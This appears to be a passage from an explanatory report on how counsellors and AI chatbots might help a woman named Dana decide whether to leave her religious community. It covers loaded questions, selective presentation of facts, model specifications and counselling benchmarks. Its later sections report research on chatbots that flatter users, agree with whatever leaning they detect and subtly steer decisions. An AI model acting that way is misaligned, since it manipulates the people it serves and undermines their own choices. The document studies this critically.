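- He takes her perspective before adding anything of his own, usually with a reflection, and accepts her irritation or sadness without arguing her out of it.
- He offers options she could really carry out. "You're free to go" is not much of an option if she has nowhere to sleep, and "you can always stay" is not one if she would have to lie every week. Waiting and partial arrangements belong on the list.
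- He gives reasons for what he asks or suggests: "I'm asking about your wages because you work for a relative."
- He avoids controlling language such as "you should", "you owe it to them" and "you owe it to yourself", and gives her time to answer.
- He stays as warm and interested when she defends the community as when she criticises it.

Supporting someone's autonomy doesn't guarantee a neutral aim. Teachers who support autonomy still want their pupils to learn algebra. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) is about how people come to adopt important but uninteresting activities, so the technique has a history of making other people's goals acceptable. Chirkov describes a study of Pakistani families which concluded that an autonomy-supportive home helps children take on their parents' values, including acceptance of other people's will. A clergyman who hopes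 Dana will stay could therefore take her perspective, give reasons and never raise his voice, and so could a former member who hopes she will leave.

Questionnaires are unlikely to detect this. Patients rate their doctors on the Health Care Climate Questionnaire, students rate their teachers on the Learning Climate Questionnaire, and young people rate their mothers and fathers on the Perceptions of Parents Scale. All three measure how much support people feel they get. If a counsellor steered Dana so gently that she didn't notice, she might still give him the highest rating.

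### Questions and what they presuppose

Motivational interviewing uses open questions, such as "How do things stand with your flat?" Closed questions, such as "Do you rent from a member?", ask only for a yes, a no or a short fact. SAMHSA warns that a run of closed questions can feel like an interrogation and make clients think there is a right answer. But closed questions are useful for establishing facts, and they may be fair.

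A leading question, such as "You'd miss the holidays, wouldn't you?", suggests the answer that the counsellor expects. A loaded question contains an assumption that Dana has not accepted. The counsellor can check for one by imagining both a yes and a no. If he asks, "Have you stopped letting your parents run your life?", either answer concedes that they ran it. Open questions can be loaded too. "What keeps you trapped there?" assumes that she is trapped.

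Here are five loaded questions and a fairer version of each. The first three favour leaving, and the last two favour staying.

| Loaded question | Fairer question | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "What's stopping you from leaving?" | "What matters to you as you think about staying, leaving or something in between?" | The original treats leaving as the natural course and her attachments as obstacles. The new version lets her family count as something she values. |
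| "How long has your family been controlling you?" | "What happens at home when you disagree with your parents?" | "Controlling" is a verdict. Asking what happens lets Dana describe threats, or an argument followed by dinner, and judge for herself. |
| "When will you start living for yourself?" | "Which parts of your week feel freely chosen, and which don't?" | The original confuses autonomy with independence. Dana may look after her grandmother entirely by choice. |
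| "How could you do that to your mother?" | "How do you think each choice would affect your mother, and how much does that matter to you?" | The original accuses her. "Each choice" includes staying and hiding her doubts, which may also affect her mother. |
| "Do you really want to throw away everything you grew up with?" | "What from your upbringing, if anything, would you want to keep wherever you live?" | She might keep the songs, the language or some of the beliefs after leaving. "If anything" lets her say that she would keep none of it. |

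The fairer versions are longer and a little stiff, and they can still steer her. "What happens at home when you disagree with your parents?" makes her think about conflict at home. A counsellor who asks it should also ask what happens when she defends the community in front of her friends outside. Even if every question in a session passed the test for hidden assumptions, nine out of ten could still be about her doubts. The study of medication sessions found that people tend to talk about whichever side the question mentions.

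### Ask, offer, ask

Dana will probably need facts at some point, because she can't choose an option she has never heard of. Motivational interviewing has a procedure for giving them, which SAMHSA calls Elicit-Provide-Elicit (ask, offer, ask).

The counsellor first asks whether the client wants information, what she already knows and what she would most like to find out. He might say, "Would it help to talk about what it costs to live on your own? What have you worked out so far?" He then offers a little information without judgement, starting with what she asked for. Finally, he asks what she makes of it and gives her time to think and ask more questions. If he has told her the usual deposit on a room, she may say that she could save it by spring, or that she hadn't realised how good her present arrangement is.

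SAMHSA advises counsellors to emphasise any change talk in the client's reply. With Dana, a counsellor should omit this emphasis and follow up both answers equally.

He also has to decide which facts to mention. Nearly every topic includes some facts that would make it easier to leave and others that would make it easier to stay, or to stay on different terms.

| Topic | If she is thinking of leaving | If she is thinking of staying or a compromise |
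|---|---|---|
| Law | How much notice a landlord must give her | Whether a relative who employs her may dismiss her for missing services |
| Money | Rents and wages outside | What she could save in a year in the shop |
| Housing | Rooms she could afford, and emergency places | A flat of her own near her parents |
| Support | Groups for former members | Sympathetic clergy, and groups for members with doubts |

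The answers on law depend on the country, and a married Dana would also need to know how its courts decide custody.

A calculation with invented figures shows how far the counsellor's selection of facts alone could move her. Suppose she gives herself an even chance of being content outside, which is odds of 1 to 1. The counsellor knows six true and independent facts. Three are encouraging, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. The other three are discouraging, and each divides the odds by 1.5.

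All six facts: 1.5³ ÷ 1.5³ = 1, or a 50% chance

Only the encouraging ones: 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, or a 77% chance

Only the discouraging ones: 1 ÷ 1.5³ ≈ 0.30, or a 23% chance

He has told her nothing false and offered no opinion, but her estimate of her chances could be 77% or 23% depending on which facts he left out. A real person's estimate would shift less neatly, and she might suspect that the list was one-sided. She can recognize "I think you should go" as advice and reject it, as Rogers expected independent clients to do, but she may not realize that he has selected the facts.

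He can do this even with a single source. From the survey of former Orthodox Jews, he could tell Dana only about the half who got on with their religious relatives, or only about the quarter who did not. A fair counsellor mentions both groups and the bias in how the researchers recruited respondents.

Letting Dana choose the topics helps, but she won't ask about a clergyman who is patient with doubters if she has never heard of one. The counsellor can read out the whole list of topics before she chooses. Giving her equal numbers of facts for each side is not necessarily fair. Dana has lived in the community for 29 years and may know little about rents outside, so the facts she lacks may mostly concern life after leaving. Learning them will move her toward leaving if they are encouraging and toward staying if they are grim, but withholding them would also influence her, by keeping her dependent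 on what she has heard at home.

### When affection depends on the choice

Parents show conditional regard when they give a child more affection for meeting their expectations, or withdraw it when she doesn't. In 1959, Rogers wrote that children treated this way would come to believe they were worth loving only on certain conditions. In self-determination theory, the harm comes from making the child give up some autonomy or some closeness to her parents, when she needs both. Dana's community does something similar if it limits contact with people who leave. Friends outside would be doing it too if they only wanted to see her while she was in the process of leaving.

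*Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) combined 31 samples of children, adolescents and young adults. Most studies used versions of the Domain-Specific Perceptions of Parental Conditional Regard Scale, whose 24 items include feeling that one would lose much of a father's affection by doing badly at school. The last column in the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between people that conditional regard could statistically account for.

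| What went with more conditional regard | Correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Acting out of guilt or for approval (introjection) | 0.33 | 11% |
| Self-esteem that depends on success | 0.29 | 8% |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 | 5% |
| Closeness in relationships | −0.24 | 6% |

Depressive symptoms were more strongly linked to withdrawn affection, and introjection to extra affection. Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues (2025) consider both controlling, since both use the child's need to belong by making affection a reward. *Conditional Regard in the Classroom* makes the same point about teachers whose extra warmth depends on compliance. A chatbot has no affection to withdraw, but Dana may still learn which kind of remark to make if its replies are warmer whenever she criticises her family, or whenever she praises them.

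Haines and Schutte left out studies of conditional regard for religious behaviour because there were too few. Itzhaki-Braun, Itzhaky and Yablon provide some evidence of that kind in *Predictors of High-School Dropout Among Ultraorthodox Jewish Youth* (2020). They surveyed 261 Israeli males aged 14 to 21 from ultra-Orthodox families. Of these, 61 were still in a yeshiva but at risk of dropping out, 131 had moved to a programme for dropouts, and 69 were in no education at all. They asked each participant whether his parents were warmer than usual when the participant kept the commandments and colder when he fell short, and asked the same about people in the community.

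Each extra point of coldness from the community, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of being out of education altogether rather than still in a yeshiva (1 ÷ 0.62). For conditional warmth from parents, the figure was about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.59). Conditional warmth from the community had no significant link with dropping out, and an earlier study by the same researchers associated it with higher well-being. The researchers suggest that young people accept such approval as a normal part of membership. If so, a counsellor shouldn't assume that Dana finds her neighbours' approval oppressive.

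The survey took place at a single moment, so it cannot show that coldness drives young people away. Neighbours may have turned cold because a boy had already dropped out. Leaving a yeshiva is also different from leaving the community, and 67% of the participants still called themselves ultra-Orthodox.

The same doubt about cause and effect applies to the much larger literature on autonomy support. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024), a meta-analysis by Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, covers 238 studies and 126,423 people. Parents' support for autonomy correlated with children's well-being at r = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.33), and this held across world regions and in both more and less individualist countries. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of children with above-average support would have above-average well-being,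 compared with about 40% of the rest. Supporting autonomy may improve children's well-being, but parents may also find it easier to give a cheerful child more freedom. An unhappy child may also remember the same parents as more controlling, which could affect the many studies of conditional regard that asked young people to describe both their parents and their own feelings.

Dana is 29 and is talking to a counsellor, not a parent. In a meta-analysis of how people support one another's psychological needs, Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024) found that some effects were smaller in older samples and when more time passed between measurements. Support for competence and relatedness had effects beyond those of support for autonomy, and support from equals had effects beyond those of support from people in authority. A counsellor could therefore ask Dana whom she can talk to as an equal, inside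 and outside the community, and whether those people would still want to see her whatever she decided.

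## What models are told to do and how well they do it

OpenAI has a rule for questions much like Dana's. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI called this "guiding—not deciding".

Weighing pros and cons, known as a decisional balance, left undecided people slightly less committed in Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments. If it has the same effect on ChatGPT's users, the rule will make some of them a little more likely to stay with the boyfriend, or in the community, at least for a while.

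OpenAI also proposed judging its own work by asking whether we would feel reassured if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support. Dana's mother and Dana's friends outside the community may all love her, but her mother would find different conversations reassuring than her friends would.

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called for models that help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists maximising users' autonomy, as far as is safe and feasible, among its general principles.

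The October edition also added a section called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, with examples that include relationship advice. OpenAI put the section at the root level, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can override it. Dana has ties to both her family and her friends outside the community. A model applying the section would favour staying if it urged her to stay close to her family, and might favour leaving if it urged her to see more of her friends.

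Other rules are defaults, which users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a firmer default, which only an explicit instruction can override. Dana could ask for the strongest case for staying and get it. An organisation that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could also instruct it to take a side. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other organisations' chatbots. If Dana uses one from a group for former members or a religious publisher, she may not be able to see its instructions.

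OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to autonomy support.

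Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the new examples. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her it is assuming this and lets her correct it. If Dana has complained about the prayers before, a model could say, "I'm assuming that honesty about belief matters most to you. Is that still right?" It should not adopt a viewpoint just because she seems to want to hear it.

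The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may still mention things the user has overlooked and help her reflect, for example when a choice "that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments." For Dana, that choice could be leaving, if her deeper commitment is to honesty, or staying, if it is to her family. A model that brought up only one of these commitments would steer her even if it didn't decide for her. thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

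Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. These aims could conflict if Dana leaned toward a choice that seemed bad for her, and Claude would then have to use its judgement.

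Models do not always follow these documents. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. OpenAI had earlier said such gaps arise because training may lag behind new rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. It also said a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. A model that handles the boyfriend question well may still handle Dana's badly, since hers also involves her job, home and religion.

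*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT and reports that its newer models comply better in its own tests. Still, a model is more likely to break a rule at least once in a long conversation. If a model followed a rule in 79% of its replies, independently each time, only about 9% of ten-reply conversations would have no lapse (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09).

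### Four ways to give a model a technique

ChatGPT's rule about break-ups relies on default training, in which the developer rewards replies that follow its rules until the model tends to follow them without a reminder. When Dana types her question into an ordinary chatbot, she gets a reply from a model trained this way.

A developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the chat begins. For Dana it might read, "Give staying, leaving and compromises equal attention, and do not recommend any of them." A system prompt is easy to write, and its wording can make a large difference. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, which counselled simulated clients in Japanese about problems at work. One prompt gave only a minimal instruction.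 The other told the model to move from the present concern to a desired future, past attempts, resources and next steps, and to offer two reflections before each question. Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions with the structured prompt higher on empathy, partnership, drawing out change talk and overall quality, though there were only six sessions with each prompt.

The structured prompt would be risky for Dana because it is written for someone who wants to change something. The rest of the session would be about planning her departure if she described her desired future as a small flat and a college course, or her return if she described sitting contentedly at services with her family.

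In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on examples, such as transcripts of good counselling sessions. The model can pick up habits nobody wrote down as rules, such as which client remarks counsellors tend to follow up. If the transcripts come from alcohol clinics, it may learn to follow up reasons for change and do the same when Dana mentions leaving.

Finally, a developer can add a controller, a separate program that chooses the next counselling move, which the language model then puts into words. CAMI, a counselling system from 2025, estimates how ready the client is to change, then chooses a strategy and a topic that might motivate them. It uses motivational interviewing, so its controller is designed to move the client toward a change.

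Someone could instead write a program for a decisional balance that counts the questions and reflections about staying, leaving and compromises, then asks next about the option with the lowest count. If Dana had answered four questions about her doubts and one about her grandmother, the next would be about her grandmother. Programmers can inspect such a rule more easily than habits a model learned in training. But Dana might find the conversation mechanical, and the program would have to classify her remarks correctly. "I can't bear another holiday like the last one" could be about her beliefs, her family or a relative's death.

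### What the MITI measures

Researchers often use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) to test whether a counsellor or a model is doing motivational interviewing. Raters give a session four global scores from 1 to 5 and count certain things the counsellor says. The table shows the thresholds that *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) used with version 4.2 of the code.

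| Measure | How raters calculate it | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | Average of "cultivating change talk" and "softening sustain talk" | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | Average of "partnership" and "empathy" | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Share of reflections that add meaning to what the client said | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | Number of reflections divided by number of questions | 1 | 2 |

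Raters also count behaviours that fit the method, such as seeking collaboration, and behaviours that break its rules, such as confrontation.

A counsellor gets the lowest mark for softening sustain talk if they consistently draw out a client's reasons against the change, as a decisional balance requires. Suppose a rater scores three of Dana's sessions twice, first with leaving as the target change and then with recommitting to the community. The scores below are invented.

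| What the counsellor does | Technical score if the target is leaving | Technical score if the target is recommitting |
|---|---|---|
| Steers her skilfully toward leaving | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Draws out both sides equally | (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 | (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Steers her skilfully toward recommitting | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 |

The even-handed counsellor scores below the "fair" threshold of 3 whichever target the rater uses, while each of the other two gets full marks for one target. A high technical score is evidence of skill at directional counselling, but not of neutrality. The relational score doesn't depend on the target, so it can't show whether a counsellor favours one option either.

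The MITI would be more useful for Dana's case if the rater scored each session twice. A four-point gap between the two scores for cultivating change talk would show that the counsellor leaned strongly towards one choice, and equal scores would suggest balance. The rater would also have to check that both scores were reasonably high, because a counsellor who never discussed the decision would get equal scores too.

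The MITI also takes time to learn. Kiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters had 39 to 40 hours of structured training and still reached only fair agreement on some scales. Many researchers don't use it. Jha and colleagues mention a review of 15 studies of language models and motivational interviewing. All 15 reported that the approach was feasible and acceptable to users, but only six had checked fidelity in any way.

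### Ten models compared with a psychiatrist

Jha and colleagues, most of whom work at a psychiatric institute in Bengaluru, India, tested ten models that were near the top of a public ranking in May 2025. Three were proprietary (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) and seven were open-source.

The researchers wrote 100 conversations about alcohol or tobacco, using training videos and their own memories of clients. They dropped four after a review, and an addiction psychiatrist rewrote the therapist's lines in the other 96 to fit the method as well as she could. Each model then wrote its own version of every therapist line. For each line, the researchers gave it the conversation up to that point, with the psychiatrist's earlier lines instead of its own.

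Eight of the ten models reached at least the "fair" threshold on all four measures. None of the models confronted the client or did anything else that raters count as breaking the method's rules. The psychiatrist was best at the behaviours that fit the method.

The researchers then gave the three strongest models 34 real sessions that an addiction psychiatrist had recorded with 30 patients.

| Measure in the clinical sessions | Psychiatrist | Three models |
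|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | more than 2.8 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

The researchers also ranked the psychiatrist and the three models on each session, with a penalty for long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. In a separate test on the written conversations, two other psychiatrists tried to identify which therapist lines came from a model and were right 56% of the time. They knew that about two thirds of the conversations involved a model, and answering "model" every time would have been more accurate.

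These results show that models can produce the kinds of statement that score well on the MITI, but the comparison favoured the models. The psychiatrist in the clinic had to reply in real time, face to face. The researchers had also repeatedly refined the models' prompt to make them follow the method more closely, so the scores don't show what Dana would get from an ordinary chatbot. The ratings could also have been biased against the models, because the psychiatrist who wrote the human lines was one of the two raters and might have recognised her own work, even though the researchers hid the source of each transcript.

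A score of 96% for complex reflections may not be desirable for Dana. If she says, "I felt nothing at the service", a complex reflection might be "You're starting to feel that you don't belong there" or "You miss how it used to feel." Both are reasonable guesses, but they lead the conversation in opposite directions. A model that guesses in almost every reflection has many chances to steer the conversation, and Dana may not correct it every time.

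### Why fixed replies hide steering

In the benchmark, the psychiatrist's line replaced the model's at each turn, so the client's next line stayed the same whatever the model wrote. If a model wrote a question about a smoker's daughter where the psychiatrist had asked about his cough, the smoker would still talk about his cough. The researchers did this to keep the conversations coherent and to give every model the same material. But the test cannot show how a client responds to a model, or whether the model detects its own misunderstandings. The model also never has to recover from its mistakes.

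Fixed replies make steering especially hard to measure because it can build up gradually. Suppose Dana's next remark is equally likely to be about leaving or staying, and each slightly slanted reply from a model multiplies the odds of talk about leaving by 1.1 (an invented figure).

After one reply: odds of 1.1 to 1, or a 52% chance

After 12 replies: odds of 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 to 1, or a 76% chance

The written conversations had a median of 12 therapist lines, and the clinical sessions had more than 60. Fixed replies would hide even the initial change from 50% to 52%, because the client's next line is already written.

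### Simulated clients and real smokers

A simulated client is a language model that plays the client and responds to what the counsellor has just said. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 83 simulated smokers, each with a background, reasons for quitting, barriers and possible next steps.

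The conversation has three stages. First, the counsellor has to draw out from the smoker at least one reason for quitting and one barrier. Next, a running score over the last ten turns rises when the smoker speaks in favour of quitting and falls when he speaks against it. Once the score reaches 3, he will discuss next steps, and the conversation succeeds if he commits to quitting or another change. He reveals at most one new item from his profile per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about it. He ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps asking for a commitment too early, or if what he says turns too far against quitting.

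Zhu and colleagues used these simulated smokers to test three chatbot counsellors, all running on GPT-5.2. One was deliberately persuasive and confrontational, one had a standard motivational interviewing prompt, and one had the same prompt plus signals about the stage of the conversation to help it choose a strategy. The new simulated smokers distinguished good counselling from bad more clearly than simpler ones that had access to their whole profile from the start. They also revealed less information prematurely and invented fewer details.

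A neutral counsellor would do badly on this test. Suppose it used a simulated Dana, with leaving as the change, and added a point for each reason she gave for leaving and subtracted one for each reason for staying. A counsellor who drew out five of each would score zero and never reach the stage of discussing next steps, so the test would count the session as a failure. The first stage would suit a decisional balance much better if it required several reasons on each side.

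The test is also partly circular. Programmers designed the simulated smokers to refuse to open up, or to argue against quitting, when the counsellor breaks the rules of motivational interviewing, so their behaviour can't confirm that real people respond that way. In the 2018 meta-analysis of real sessions, skilled counsellors heard more sustain talk as well as more change talk.

Real smokers have used one of the three counsellors, MIBot. Its system prompt emphasises reflective listening and tells it to draw out ambivalence and change talk before planning. Mahmood and colleagues tested it online in 2025 with 106 smokers. Before the conversation and again a week later, the smokers rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that they could quit. The average rating rose by 1.7 points, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the rise might have come from spending a week thinking about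 quitting. An automated rater judged that 98% of the chatbot's replies fitted the method. The profiles for the 83 simulated smokers came from the transcripts of these conversations.

MIBot's result is at least about people, but a similar rise in confidence would be hard to interpret in Dana's case. If she became more confident that she could manage outside the community, she might leave, or she might feel less trapped and be happier to stay.

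Researchers who want to score hundreds of conversations may use language models as raters too. To test how far such ratings can be trusted, Kiuchi and colleagues had four models and the 15 experts rate the same 18 simulated sessions on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the models' average scores were than the experts'.

| Rater | Softening sustain talk | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
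| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.93 | +1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.99 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.18 | +1.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.50 | +1.93 |

If the experts were right, all four models were too generous on both scales. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts on cultivating change talk and partnership, so the problem varies with what the model is rating. Some models also gave very similar scores each time they rated a session, but were no closer to the experts. The experts had no joint training for the study and are an imperfect standard, and the sessions came from early 2024 models. Even so, a model that misjudges how a counsellor handles reasons against a change might also misjudge whether Dana's reasons for staying got a fair hearing. Researchers should have people check at least a sample of such a model's ratings.

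### How a chat differs from a counselling room

Dana's counsellor and a chatbot would both usually hear only her side of the story. But the counsellor could also see her hesitate or cry, and after several months he would know which complaints come and go. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. If Dana writes after a quarrel with her father, the model may assume that evening is typical of her life at home. It can partly compensate by asking "How would your sister describe what happened?" or "Would you have written this last week?"

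A chatbot may also do most of the talking. In Jha and colleagues' clinical sessions, patients typically spoke about 19 words at a time. If a model answers each 19 words with 27 to 46 of its own, it produces 59% to 71% of the words in the conversation. Dana can skim a long reply more easily than she can interrupt a counsellor, but long replies leave the model more room to select and emphasise particular points. She could ask it to answer in one or two sentences.

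Counsellors need continuing supervision to keep practising motivational interviewing well, and Jha and colleagues note that some may never acquire its spirit even with supervision. A supervisor might notice that a counsellor asks about Dana's doubts every week but has never asked about the holidays. An ordinary chat has no supervisor, although a developer can test a model on far more conversations than any supervisor could hear. Dana can do some of the checking herself by asking the model to list every question it has asked her about staying, leaving and compromises. The list may contain mistakes, but she can compare it with the conversation.

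She can also write to a chatbot at two in the morning, when a counsellor is unlikely to be available. A chatbot could help if she lives far from any counsellor outside the community, can't pay for one or would be recognised in the waiting room. But a week between appointments gives her time to change her mind, whereas she could ask a chatbot the same question every night until she got an answer that suited her mood. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but they would not stop her from asking again the next day. She could do as Franklin did and add to one list over several days, in a single chat, before asking for any summary.

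The transcript is a record of Dana's doubts, which makes it both useful and dangerous to her. A counsellor keeps notes in his office under a duty of confidentiality, whereas her chat may stay on a phone or family computer that her relatives also use. If her uncle, who is also her employer, finds "Should I leave?" in the history, he learns about her doubts before she has decided whether to tell anyone. A married member might also have to worry about a court obtaining the chats in a custody dispute.

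Many chatbots also remember facts from earlier conversations. If Dana shares an account with her sisters, one of them might ask for a cheap recipe and get a reply that mentions saving for a deposit on a flat. Under the revised Model Spec, models should respect privacy when they use these facts, Infobae reports, but a model may not detect that someone else is typing.

Before she starts, Dana could set up her own account with a password nobody else knows, turn off memory and notification previews, and use a temporary chat that doesn't appear in the history. She should also check whether the browser keeps a record and whether anyone has installed monitoring software on the device. If she can't be sure, she would be safer using a device her family never handles.

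## Agreement with the user and caution about leaving

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot on Tuesday whether she should leave her community, after her father shouted at her for missing a service. That Saturday, while visiting a friend in town, she misses her grandmother and the singing, and asks whether she is right to stay in the community. The chatbot may be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever leaning it detects in her message, and so encourage her to leave on Tuesday and to stay on Saturday. It may also favour repair and delay on both days, which steers her toward staying. Researchers have found both tendencies in chatbots.

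### Answers that follow the user's wishes

*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) reports an early test of five models that developers have since replaced. Each model answered 100 questions, 20 each about ending a relationship, quitting a job, having children, moving abroad and making a large investment. The model explained its view and chose an answer on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with "need more information" in the middle. The researchers then sent one of seven follow-up prompts and recorded whether the answer changed. Some prompts asked for a clear decision, others contradicted the model, and two stated what the user wanted and told the model to agree.

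Most models moved towards "yes" when the user wanted to go ahead, and almost all moved towards "no" when the user did not. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat moved towards "no" in more than 70% of cases. In nearly all the questions, "no" meant leaving things as they were, so caution may have added to the models' tendency to agree with users who did not want to go ahead. But a model that had already answered "yes" could not move further up the scale.

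Dana is unlikely to write anything as blunt as "Agree with me." A model that agrees when told to may only be following an instruction, and might not respond the same way to a hint.

Cahyono and Subramanian also let the models answer freely and counted the questions in each reply.

| Model | Replies with no questions | Replies with six or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 1% |
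| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5% | 61% |

DeepSeek-Chat asked the most questions but was also among the models that changed their position most readily when the user didn't want to act. So a model that asks Dana many questions may still change its position once she says what she wants. Six questions in one reply also read like a questionnaire, and she may answer only the last.

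### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

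They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about an invented conflict and a model's reply to it. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic model or one that did not automatically take the user's side. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's average ratings were than the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

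| Rating | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the user was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The effect on people's own conflicts is more relevant to Dana, and it is still large for a single conversation. But the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far sycophancy alone moved people. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the other model agreed with the human consensus that the user was wrong, so it was influencing people too, in the opposite direction. A third group that talked to no model would have helped separate the two influences. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, so we don't know who went on to apologise.

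The sycophantic model less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or considered that person's point of view. If Dana described Tuesday's quarrel to such a model, her father's side might never come up, and she would become less willing to make peace with him. If she had quarrelled with a friend outside the community who called her a coward for staying, she might lose a friend she would need if she left. So a sycophantic model can push her towards leaving or staying, depending on whom she is angry with.

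### Fewer words about leaving

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, found models leaning in one direction. He took 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice and gave each to four small, inexpensive models, with no instructions about how to reply. He then compared their replies with the top-voted comment on each post, using a count of words:

leave ratio = leaving words ÷ (leaving words + staying words)

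The leaving words include "leave", "break up", "divorce" and "walk away". The staying words include "stay", "communicate", "work on", "forgive" and "compromise". The reply "You could leave, but first try to communicate and find a compromise" has one leaving word and two staying words, so its ratio is 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33.

The table gives the ratios for all the posts and for 153 on which commenters strongly agreed, meaning that at least 70% of the substantial comments used leaving language.

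| Source of advice | All posts | Posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The ratio is based on a word count that ignores grammar, so "don't leave him" adds a leaving word and "you don't have to stay" adds a staying word. "Run" is on the leaving list, so a remark about how Dana helps to run the shop would raise the ratio. A ratio of 0.40 therefore does not mean that DeepSeek recommends leaving in 40% of its replies. Because of these limits, two people compared 50 pairs of replies by hand. In the 20 pairs where both saw a difference in how far the replies favoured leaving, they always agreed on which reply favoured it more. The models probably favour leaving less than the commenters do, but the ratios are too crude to measure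 the gap exactly.

Van Nuenen argues that the models cap direct advice, because the gap is widest where the forum's commenters are most certain. Some of that widening arises because he chose the 153 posts for comments full of words about leaving, so the human ratio was bound to be high. The models' ratios also rose on these posts. GPT-4.1-nano's went up by about two thirds, from 0.22 to 0.37, while the top comments' went up by half. The models seem to have responded to the situation, but from a much lower starting point.

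His stronger evidence comes from 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving some kind of harm. The models' average leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. On posts that no model classified as involving harm, the models averaged 0.28. A failure to detect harm can't explain the low ratios on the 891 posts.

Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is not a standard of correctness. Its members vote for blunt and confident advice, so the top comment is more extreme than what most friends or relatives would say. Commenters hear one side, can't check whether the person could afford to leave, and rarely learn what happened next. They also agree most on stories they have seen many times. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the 153 posts but only 8% of all posts. Family conflict and cultural differences appear among the 153 less than half as often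 as in the whole collection. Commenters agree least on problems like Dana's.

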